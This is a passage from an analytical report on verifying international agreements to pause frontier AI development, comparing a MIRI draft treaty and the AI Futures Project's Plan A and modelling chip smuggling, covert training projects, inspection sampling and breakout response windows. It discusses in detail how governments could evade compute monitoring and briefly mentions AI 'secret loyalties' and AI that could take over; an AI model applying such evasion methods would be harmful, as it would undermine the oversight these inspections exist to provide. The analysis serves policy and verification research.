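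Governments could tolerate inspection more easily if they kept military computing out of the data centres they opened to inspectors, as Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They call the tension between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They estimate that nobody can yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious work could make this possible. The INF sensor is an encouraging precedent, although it had to recognise only a few types of missile, which did not change from month to month.

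AI may differ most from CFCs in the substitutes available. A refrigerator with the new coolant keeps food just as cold, so people lost very little by giving up CFCs. Today's models and specialised tools could provide many of the benefits people want from AI, such as better medical diagnosis, without further progress towards superintelligence, but they wouldn't satisfy a government that wants superintelligence for the power it would bring. Better algorithms running on permitted chips could also undermine an AI treaty, as extra warheads undermined the SALT freeze.

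A penalty for staying out is the easiest of these features to add, because every serious AI developer needs chips and few companies can make the best ones. But the Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked on countries that wanted refrigerators, not on a rival convinced it could dominate the others by staying out.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers (2026) draw on past cooperation to examine what the US and China could verify today. They conclude that verification could help the countries cooperate on a wider range of risks, but that governments first have to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Some methods are much more mature than others, and finding arrangements that both countries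 would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

They also want the two countries to develop the tools in a way that both can trust. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) similarly recommends doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Such work could matter even if neither government wants a pause now. The INF negotiators rejected one inspection scheme but had a better one within a few years, and by then Moscow had a leader willing to accept it.

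## How an AI agreement could be evaded

Two proposals describe an AI agreement in enough detail for us to look for ways to evade it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project recommends this course but doesn't predict that governments will take it.

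### What the two proposals would forbid

The draft treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Developers could modify existing models, but with no more than 10²³ operations. For any run above 10²², a developer would have to show its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable or violations harder to detect.

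A second set of limits covers chips. Anyone with more than 16 *H100-equivalents*, each with the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running together, 16 H100s would perform 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Governments would have 120 days to register every larger cluster and would need approval for each later transfer of chips.

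Plan A begins with an accounting of AI chips, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's detailed guide to the scenario. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first, and within a year the accounts cover every company with more than about 2,800. All new training stops during that year, though existing models keep running. Training restarts in 2030 under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, and developers have to publish almost all their research. Progress pauses in 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, and resumes cautiously towards superintelligence from 2040.

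Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, adds that nearly all chips would go to licensed data centres. Each country could send auditors to the other's data centres and chip factories.

Under either proposal, inspectors have to check that declared data centres do only what the rules allow, and that there are no undeclared ones. They could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Engineers still have to build or test much of the hardware.

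If each of the six layers misses half of all violations, and the layers fail independently, fewer than 2 percent of violations escape detection. But the three hardware layers cover only chips that inspectors know about. That leaves the three human layers to detect a secret data centre, which would have a 12.5 percent chance of escaping them all.

### Undeclared chips

According to the draft treaty, 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide because of the size of the buildings and the power they use. Intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of about 10,000. It is uncertain whether they could find clusters of 1,000, and finding clusters of fewer than 100 would probably be quite difficult. To find small clusters, governments would depend on sales records, informants and interviews with people who build data centres.

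New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count components at each stage of production and watch the disposal of faulty parts. These checks would be less reliable in a country with its own chip industry, where a government that wanted to cheat could help a factory falsify its records.

Smugglers have already used falsified records to export AI chips illegally. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000.

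Epoch AI uses indictments and investigative reporting to estimate how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Smugglers have to divert each chip from the legal supply chain and then resell it in China, so Epoch can make one estimate from evidence of diversion and another from evidence of resale. An inspector could use the same approach to look for chips that disappear from one set of records without appearing in another. For example, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia.

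Smuggled chips may be running in ordinary data centres rather than hidden. A Chinese company using them this way would have to declare them under an agreement, and in Plan A both governments offer cash and amnesty to people who come forward. But a government that wanted a secret stockpile would find dealers who already knew how to supply it.

A cheating government might also try to train a model on ordinary phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would require 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Too many people would notice an effort of that size. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

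In a post defending the treaty, one of its drafters at MIRI guesses that governments would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and thinks this is probably too few to be a major concern. The next table tests that judgment, using the draft's assumptions about how efficiently chips run and treating each hidden stock as one well-connected cluster.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach the treaty's limit (10²⁴) | Time to reach 1,000 times the limit |
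|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 500,000 | 34 minutes | 23 days |

At the low end of the guess, a violator could easily break the limit but would struggle to go far beyond it. At the high end, it could finish a very large training run in less than a month. The drafter's confidence therefore also depends on the violator's need for experiments before the final run, people to conduct them, and methods good enough to turn its compute into a dangerous system.

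### How far a covert project could get

The most quoted figure for Plan A is that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Hamamoto points out that this figure comes from Astral Codex Ten, and that in the scenario itself each side is confident the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. The project's separate analysis of covert projects estimates an 80 percent chance that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This estimate assumes a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, and competent American monitoring.

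In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The middle estimate for the hidden stock is about 1.5 million, or 0.75 percent, before accounting for the chance of discovery. In the branch that follows a covert project, the project has about 500,000, or 0.25 percent. The 1.5 percent that inspectors miss is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the range and six times the fictional project's share.

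The main reason to expect such a project to be slow is its lack of compute. About half of the 200 million chips are used for AI research and development, which is 200 times the project's 500,000. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster.

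We can apply this rule in reverse to see how much slower a covert effort would be. In the project's comparison of plans, an open race takes about a year to get from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over. The next table shows how long a covert effort would take to make the same progress. The second column compares it with an open race that uses all 100 million research chips. The third assumes that rival companies share those chips and the leader has a quarter of them.

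| Hidden H100-equivalents | If the open race uses 100 million | If the leader uses 25 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 41 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 million | 19 years | 7 years |
| 3 million | 12 years | 4 years |

Astral Codex Ten reports the project's own result for a country that hides 1.5 percent of its compute as more than a decade. A reasonable change to one assumption can move the table's answer from a similar length to less than half that. The table also omits several important factors, including better algorithms reaching the covert project, the chance of detection, and how far AI has advanced when the deal begins.

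The AI Futures Project's team acknowledges substantial uncertainty, and its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario. In one reply, a team member is very confident that no covert project would exist by 2040 in the scenario, because of improved technology such as lie detectors. Without that technology, the team member is less certain but still thinks someone would very likely detect a project with 500,000 chips. The team considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated coding. In its scenario, the deal starts about a year before then.

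The published estimate concerns Chinese cheating, but China would also worry about American cheating. Forethought puts the United States' share of world compute before the deal at 80 percent and China's at 8 percent. If so, 1.5 million missing chips would be nearly a tenth of China's stock but less than 1 percent of America's. Chinese inspectors would therefore have to detect a proportionally much smaller discrepancy while checking far more chips.

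Governments that had stopped their own frontier research might also lose track of what a covert project could do with a given number of chips. The drafter at MIRI considers letting international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as a cheater might have, but has mixed feelings about the idea and sometimes thinks it means that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff".

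### Forbidden work in declared data centres

Data centres use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers (*inference*). An agreement that allows inference but restricts training therefore needs a way to tell the two apart. Inspectors could make sure that the chips were switched off, but that would also prevent the inference that the agreement allows.

Chips training a large model together normally exchange huge amounts of data, while chips serving a model to customers mostly receive questions and send back text. Plan A would use this difference by removing the fast connections between racks of chips and recording what passes through the slower ones. This would make ordinary training much slower, but it wouldn't rule out all training, because researchers have developed methods that need far less communication. There is little evidence on how well those methods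 work across thousands of racks.

Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the recorded work to check that an approved program produced the results. If their computer has 1 percent of the data centre's capacity and runs ten times less efficiently, it can recheck one task in every 1,000. An operator who fakes 1,000 tasks has a 37 percent chance of avoiding the sample, but one who fakes 5,000 has less than a 1 percent chance. Inspectors can therefore police a very large site with a small computer, as long as the operator can't predict the sample and the forbidden work takes thousands of tasks.

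Rerunning a task doesn't show what the program was for. An operator might disguise training as something permitted, so inspectors would need to understand the code they approved. If they can read it, they may learn the developer's secrets or see customers' private data, which is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Cryptographic proofs could confirm that an approved program ran, without revealing its contents, but in one small experiment, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation. Inspectors could still use such proofs on a tiny random sample.

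Few people doubt that this equipment would be affordable. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, put the cost of the first devices at several billion dollars. The devices would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. The timing is less certain. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years. The draft treaty cites two to five years for secure features on the chips themselves, and would rely on inspectors with physical access until then.

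Even permitted inference can help a covert project, because a hidden cluster can train a new model on outputs generated at a declared cluster. Inspectors might find nothing wrong at the declared cluster and so miss its part in the violation.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to one after about two and a half years to provide the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the draft treaty describes as both impractical and wrong.

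Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed to about a seventh. Another discovery on that scale could undermine an agreement with little warning.

Limits on chips wouldn't stop forbidden research. According to MIRI, early evidence suggests that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Developers usually have to test a small-scale discovery at a larger scale, however. Under the draft treaty, an unapproved technique in a monitored run would be evidence of forbidden research, but a developer with hidden chips could avoid this check.

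So the draft also restricts research, and would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors stationed inside AI companies. There is a precedent for stationing auditors this way: the US government keeps two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The drafter at MIRI guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, algorithmic progress would slow to perhaps a third of its present rate. If so, the 16-chip limit would lose as much protection in about seven and a half years as it would otherwise lose in two and a half.

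That guess assumes that people still do most of the research. Auditors who watch 500 researchers won't necessarily notice thousands of AI agents running experiments. MIRI gives this as a main reason for making an agreement early. It also acknowledges that it hasn't yet precisely defined the research it wants to ban. Without a precise definition, an auditor who found a suspicious experiment might not be able to tell whether it broke the rules.

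### Banned methods that everyone knows

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to research. Developers publish what they discover, and the participating governments decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Publication lets outsiders check whether a company is taking risks or building secret loyalties into its AI, but it also gives every potential defector a collection of banned methods. Forethought warns that a defector could gain a large advantage almost at once by using them all, and more compute will have accumulated by the time it defects.

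Inspectors could not detect this evasion by looking for secret research, because the research was legal and public. They might notice the banned method running in a declared data centre, or a system doing something that permitted models can't. If the method were running at an undeclared site, they would have to find the chips.

*AI 2040* illustrates the problem by describing a breakthrough in continual learning, an AI's ability to pick up new skills while it works. Companies around the world quickly notice the breakthrough. It would be very valuable, but it would also undermine pre-release safety tests and be a "huge gift" to any covert project.

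The AI Futures Project tries to limit the damage by steering developers towards progress that doesn't spread easily, such as large collections of training exercises or software designed for particular hardware. Forethought similarly suggests favouring algorithms that only work well with a lot of compute, so that small hidden projects gain little from them.

Some critics want American and Chinese officials to oversee each other's laboratories and keep dangerous discoveries secret from everyone else. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient method for building superintelligence. Either could use it in secret, and the agreement would last only if each feared the AI enough not to use the method, even while suspecting the other of running such an AI. Publishing the method would tempt anyone with enough chips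 to use it, so secrecy still seems safer for such a discovery. Keeping ordinary discoveries secret, however, would prevent outside researchers from spotting danger.

### Working abroad or leaving openly

A company could move forbidden work to a third country by renting chips there through a local firm. Inspectors might trace the shipment and the money, but without the host government's help they couldn't easily learn who was using the chips remotely. Both proposals therefore eventually bring in other countries, and the draft treaty would deny AI chips to those that don't join.

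Open withdrawal needs no concealment. A state could build permitted data centres, train staff on permitted models, study published methods and then leave. Allison and Herzog would call this hedging. Monitoring would show other governments accurately what the state had when it left, but it might not reveal that the state was planning to leave, because every earlier step was legal.

One option considered for the draft treaty was to reduce this danger by getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. A state that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The treaty instead leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, even though this shortens the breakout time. Plan A puts each superpower's new data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal collapsed.

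### Evidence that can be explained away

Plan A's estimate of hidden compute is the amount China could divert without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence. American officials might still see plenty of ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained power line or a missing shipment. China could offer an innocent explanation for each, as Soviet officials did when they blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths on contaminated meat.

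Suppose officials initially see a 10 percent chance that a rival is cheating, and that a certain kind of warning sign is four times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is not. One such sign raises their estimate to 31 percent, a second to 64 percent and a third to 88 percent, assuming the signs are independent. If all three come from the same informant, or from one badly kept set of records, the second and third add much less. The objection that someone can explain away each piece of evidence is therefore strongest when there is only one source, and weaker against a system with several independent layers, even if no single layer can prove a violation.

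The draft treaty would let officials resolve their suspicions through *challenge inspections*, which are visits to suspicious sites. However, its article on governance requires an executive council to approve these inspections. The council's first members are the United States and China, and it can act only if both agree. Taken literally, the article would let either country block an inspection of itself. The treaty encourages both countries to gather their own intelligence, and a refusal would also be evidence, but a government that was complying might still refuse in order to protect a military secret. The treaty could reduce this ambiguity by specifying in advance which findings oblige a country to open a site and how the country may cover unrelated secrets.

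MIRI expects that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would keep demanding more invasive inspections until they were satisfied. That is plausible, but a government that thought the danger was exaggerated would have more reason to accept a convenient explanation.

### Cheating when the rival has slowed down

An agreement makes secret AI development more worthwhile because it slows or stops the leading projects. In an open race, a government would gain little from a secret project that moved at a fortieth of the leaders' speed. Under an agreement, even a project that slow might eventually pass them.

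Countries that fear AI can still be tempted to cheat. Two countries might agree on a ceiling on AI capability because, if both went one step above it, each would gain 1 in benefits but lose 1.5 through added danger. A country that took the step alone would gain another 2 from its advantage over the other, so it would come out 1.5 ahead even if it faced the same danger. Lowering the ceiling wouldn't help, because the next step up would then be less dangerous and even more tempting. Two countries that would never secretly build superintelligence might therefore still secretly exceed the ceiling by a small amount.

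Small violations are also easier to deter. If discovery would end an agreement worth 10 to the cheater, a 15 percent chance of discovery cancels out the gain of 1.5. A government that believes it can control a much more powerful AI and expects to win outright is harder to deter.

The two proposals leave such a government different opportunities. Plan A lets permitted AI improve until 2035, so a covert project has to overtake AI that is still advancing, and the pause that follows lasts only about five years. But Plan A also publishes the algorithms the project needs. The draft treaty restricts those algorithms, which could matter a great deal to China if Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, as Kokotajlo argues according to Rodriguez and Cox. The treaty would also halt the progress of permitted AI for much longer. A project that needed 19 years would be too late to exploit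 a five-year pause but could finish during a halt of several decades.

Chips wear out, and inspectors have more chances to find them as time passes. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance of finding the project each year, it would have a 14 percent chance of staying hidden for 19 years and a 48 percent chance for seven. In the repeated weapon example, where an outright victory was worth ten times as much per period as building alone, no amount of patience could prevent cheating once the chance of winning before discovery passed about 9 percent. If the project was sure to succeed unless someone found it, both chances would be above that threshold. Raising the annual chance of discovery to 15 percent would reduce them to 5 and 32 percent, enough to deter the slower project but not the faster one.

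## How growing compute shortens the time to respond

The estimates of how long a covert project would take assumed a fixed stock of chips. But unless an agreement forbids it, factories will keep making chips and companies will keep building data centres during a pause. A government that secretly restarts its AI programme two years into a pause will have far more compute than it had when the pause began.

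*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, describes how the *response window* can get shorter every month as compute grows, even if two rivals keep a pause honestly and the gap between their AI systems stays the same. The response window is the time from the start of a breakout until a response would no longer restore the other side's position.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan models a leader and a follower that is six months behind, close to the seven months that Epoch AI measures between American and Chinese models. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has discovered. It has less to pick up as the gap narrows, so if the leader stops, the follower slows down and needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

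If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, its catch-up time is

ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is how fast this learning is at the start compared with its own research. For example, if *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is 13.2 percent, catching up takes 12 months.

The full model adds growing compute. The stock of compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles research speed, so research speed doubles every year. During the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has the same gap to close but can close it faster. Its catch-up time is 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it starts after one year, and 5.74 months if it starts after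 two.

A treaty with a fixed inspection standard would therefore become unsafe over time. Suppose it requires inspectors to find violations within ten months, and they take the full ten. If a follower starts cheating on the first day, the leader will still have two months to respond before being overtaken. If the follower starts a year later, it will have been ahead for more than a month by the time inspectors find out.

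### What cheating pays

To find out whether the countries would keep the pause, Gan gives each of them a payoff of 1 for surviving and another 4 for full control of the strategic advantages of AI. If neither side succeeds in a breakout, they share control equally. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy everything of value, is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do.

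| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6).

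Inspectors change this by giving the honest country a chance to respond. If they discover a breakout within the response window, the honest country restarts its own programme, because a race is worth more to it than waiting. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Discoveries come at random, at an average rate of *m* per month. The chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is

1 − *e*^(−*mw*).

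At a rate of 0.05 a month and a window of 12 months, for example, the chance is 45 percent.

A cheater gains 2.2 over the race payoff if it escapes detection, while an honest country is sure to gain 1.5. Cheating therefore has no advantage as long as the chance of escape is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent, so inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. In the formula, *mw* must be at least 0.383, so the required rate of discovery is 0.383/*w*, which doubles when the window is halved.

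At this threshold, a government that tried a breakout would still succeed about two times out of three. When the pause begins, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a violation, but the discovery would help only if it came within 12. The agreement holds because a government that cheats would lose more by being caught than it would gain by getting away with it.

That is enough to deter a government with exactly these payoffs. If the rival values victory slightly more than its inspectors assumed, it will cheat and probably win. Limiting a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent would require six times as much monitoring as deterrence does.

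### What the two countries would pay to prevent it

In Gan's example, monitoring at a rate of *m* discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. Deterrence requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*, where *w* is the length of the window in months. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

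The next table shows the agreement over a planned 36-month pause. The last column is a new calculation that applies the detection formula to the most monitoring the countries would accept.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Best chance of detection they would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 49% |
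| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 | 38% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 33% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 27% |

The response window falls below the critical length at month 18.9. At month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would be left with 0.70 after paying them, less than the 1.0 it could get by racing. So the agreement can fail even if nobody has cheated and the inspections work. Even on the first day, neither country would pay for inspections with a 50% chance of catching the other cheating.

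The pause would also end while it was still doing a lot to reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation of the two programmes, an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A mutual pause with safety research cuts this to 27 percent if it lasts one year, 7 percent if it lasts two and 2.3 percent if it lasts three. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than the top human experts in every field also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country still goes on to build AI at that level, the risk after a two-year pause is 79 percent, and most of the benefit disappears.

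### What would make the agreement last longer

The 18.9-month date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, and Gan finds that cooperation is possible until month 31.8. By then, so little of the 36-month pause remains that a new cheater couldn't catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.79 months but have only 12 at the start, so they never reach an agreement.

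The figure of 18.9 months is based on the assumption that a country can restart its programme as soon as it learns of a violation. If restarting takes one month, the date comes earlier, at month 14.8, and if it takes two, at month 10.9. The date is also month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

The agreement could also last longer if it required both countries to do the same safety research and checked that they did. In the baseline model, the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate. Matching the leader would cut the simulated risk of a three-year pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan cuts the 10 percent risk in the game by the same proportion, which brings the payoff from cooperation to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will pay more to prevent it. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the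 agreement lasts until month 25.5. The requirement would still extend the agreement if checking the safety research raised the price of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

Drafters could also set an early end date. If a pause lasts eleven months and the leader restarts on schedule, a follower that needs twelve months can't overtake during the pause, even if nobody notices it cheating. The countries would need a thorough inspection before each renewal, because a follower that had cheated would already be close behind. Each new pause would also have to be shorter than the last to offer the same protection, because compute would have grown.

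A leader could lengthen its response window by slowing the follower down. In the simulation, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends it to 14.9. Chip restrictions would slow the follower's research, and better security at AI laboratories would slow its learning from the leader. Plan A would instead speed up that learning, because it makes developers publish their research.

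### When the rivals are nearly equal

The 12-month window at the start comes from the follower's dependence on the leader. A follower that does more of its own research slows down less when it gets close to the leader. The next table gives Gan's results for followers that are six months behind but have kept up in different ways.

| Share of the follower's progress learned from the leader | Speed of its own research compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
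|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 0.13 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | Never |
| 0%, with equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 | Never |

The follower in the last row leaves so little time to respond that deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Halving the price of monitoring would make an agreement with this follower possible.

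The baseline may make the follower too weak to represent China. The follower's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, but by Forethought's figures, China has about a tenth as much compute as the United States. If Chinese developers used that compute as effectively as American ones, their research would run at about 0.32 of the American speed. That speed is between those in the second and third rows, where an agreement lasts between two and a half and eight months. Their research could be slower if they have worse chips or need more of them to serve customers. Nobody has measured how much of their progress comes from the leader, and the 81 percent is only the value at which the model's follower takes 12 months to catch up from six months behind.

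If the two countries are equally advanced, the first to cheat takes the lead immediately, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. Whether they can cooperate then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's model, an agreement between equals is impossible if a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is decisive. If it takes 12 months of progress, they can cooperate until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

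The leader can also cheat. The main example gives the follower a constant 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, but growing compute would shorten that time too. If 12 months of full-speed progress would make the leader's breakout decisive, the limit is again month 12.4.

How long an agreement lasts also depends on how each country expects to fare in a race. If the leader would end up with 55 percent of control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from a pause that treats both countries equally and more to gain from a breakout, so the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. If the follower would get 55 percent, it lasts until month 25.7. An agreement is therefore most fragile when the weaker country expects to do badly whether it complies or races.

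### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the dates as boundaries for particular inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The values assigned to survival and control and the cost of monitoring are all invented, and small changes to them can shift the dates considerably. The table below shows a new calculation that changes only the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone.

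| Chance of catastrophe from a lone breakout | Payoff from an unanswered breakout | Critical window (months) | How long cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.45 | 8.8 | Until about month 11 |
| 20% (baseline) | 3.2 | 6.9 | Until month 18.9 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 2.3 | Until the scheduled restart protects the leader |
| 34% or more | 2.5 or less | None | As above, without any monitoring |

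If governments put the risk from a lone breakout at 34 percent, a country no longer gains by cheating on a rival that complies, and the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. The time available to respond then matters much less, but two governments that put the risk at 15 percent would have less than a year.

Too much fear of a race can cause a different problem. When Gan replaces the game's invented risks with those from the simulation, an immediate race carries an 80 percent risk, and a leader that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart therefore isn't believable, so inspections don't deter anyone. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the leader to restart if it has to, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

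The main example also assumes, without support from the simulation, that being overtaken is a decisive defeat. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader honestly waits out all 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts with three years of additional compute and still reaches the level of top experts first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout is decisive only if it can use a temporary lead to do something lasting, such as crippling the leader's programme.

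Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is affordable, so the model shows when an agreement could hold, not that the countries would choose it. The model leaves out false alarms. It includes the financial cost of inspections but not the risk of exposing military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Both omissions make an agreement look easier to sustain. Gan points out that repeated renewals could make an agreement easier to sustain, because each country would have future cooperation to lose.

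A later breakout takes less time as long as compute keeps growing and helps a cheater's research. This pattern is more reliable than the dates. It still holds when Gan doubles the time AI would need to go from automating coding to surpassing top experts, which raises the 18.9 months only to 19.1.

### Plan A's "dry tinder"

Growing compute would also make the collapse of an agreement more dangerous. In Forethought's essay on Plan A, Tom Davidson compares the deal to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry tinder. Plan A holds back software while companies build far more data centres, partly because researchers can use the extra compute to make AI safer. If the deal fails, the same data centres can power an intelligence explosion.

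The AI Futures Project forecasts that the world's stock of compute will grow about fivefold each year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of between 1.3 and 2 each year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson calculates that the stock would be about 100 times larger by the start of 2033 and about another 100 times larger by 2040. Under the project's rule, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a 100-fold increase makes it about 25 times faster and a 10,000-fold increase makes it roughly 600 times faster.

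In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo expects a broken deal to leave the racers with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have had. Davidson's figure for 2033 falls within that range, but the figure for 2040 is far above it.

A reader of Forethought's essay objects that compute can't speed up everything. If researchers have to wait a week for the result of an experiment, more chips won't shorten the wait. The next table starts with an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 and compares Davidson's result with two others. The first uses Gan's weaker assumption that a hundredfold increase in compute makes research ten times faster. The second assumes that a tenth of the original year consists of steps that nobody can shorten.

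| When the deal collapses | Davidson's calculation | With Gan's assumption about compute | If a tenth of the year can't be shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 4 days | 5 weeks |

The reader's objection greatly weakens the most alarming figure. If even a modest amount of waiting is unavoidable, the compute added between 2033 and 2040 hardly matters. But five weeks is still very little time for a government to confirm a violation and decide how to respond.

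Davidson expects the pause to become less stable, because a government that could be defeated within weeks has a reason to move first. Davidson also expects that if a race begins, it will go faster than if there had been no deal, leaving less time to notice mistakes. The number of companies and countries with enough compute to start an intelligence explosion would also rise during the 2030s, so there would be more potential defectors to watch.

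How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. If an uncontrolled explosion is coming anyway and is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion without a deal, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avoid. To prevent this, Plan A relies on each superpower destroying the other's new data centres if the deal collapses, but Davidson doubts they would do so.

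In Gan's example, compute has grown about ninefold by the time cooperation fails at month 18.9. At the middle of Plan A's slower growth rates, ninefold growth would take nearly five years, about as long as Plan A's main pause, which runs from 2035 to 2040. Gan's dates therefore don't transfer directly to the pause, and on this point Plan A has more time than the 18.9 months would suggest.

However, the rivals would be much closer together. Davidson notes that Plan A would raise China's compute from a tenth of America's to more than half by 2040, and that published research would let China catch up in algorithms too. In Gan's model, a follower that has half the leader's compute and relies on its own research must be at least 7.3 months behind for an agreement to be possible even at the start. Plan A would therefore work only if monitoring were cheaper than Gan assumes, or if a lead of a few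 months weren't enough to dominate.

### Freezing hardware instead

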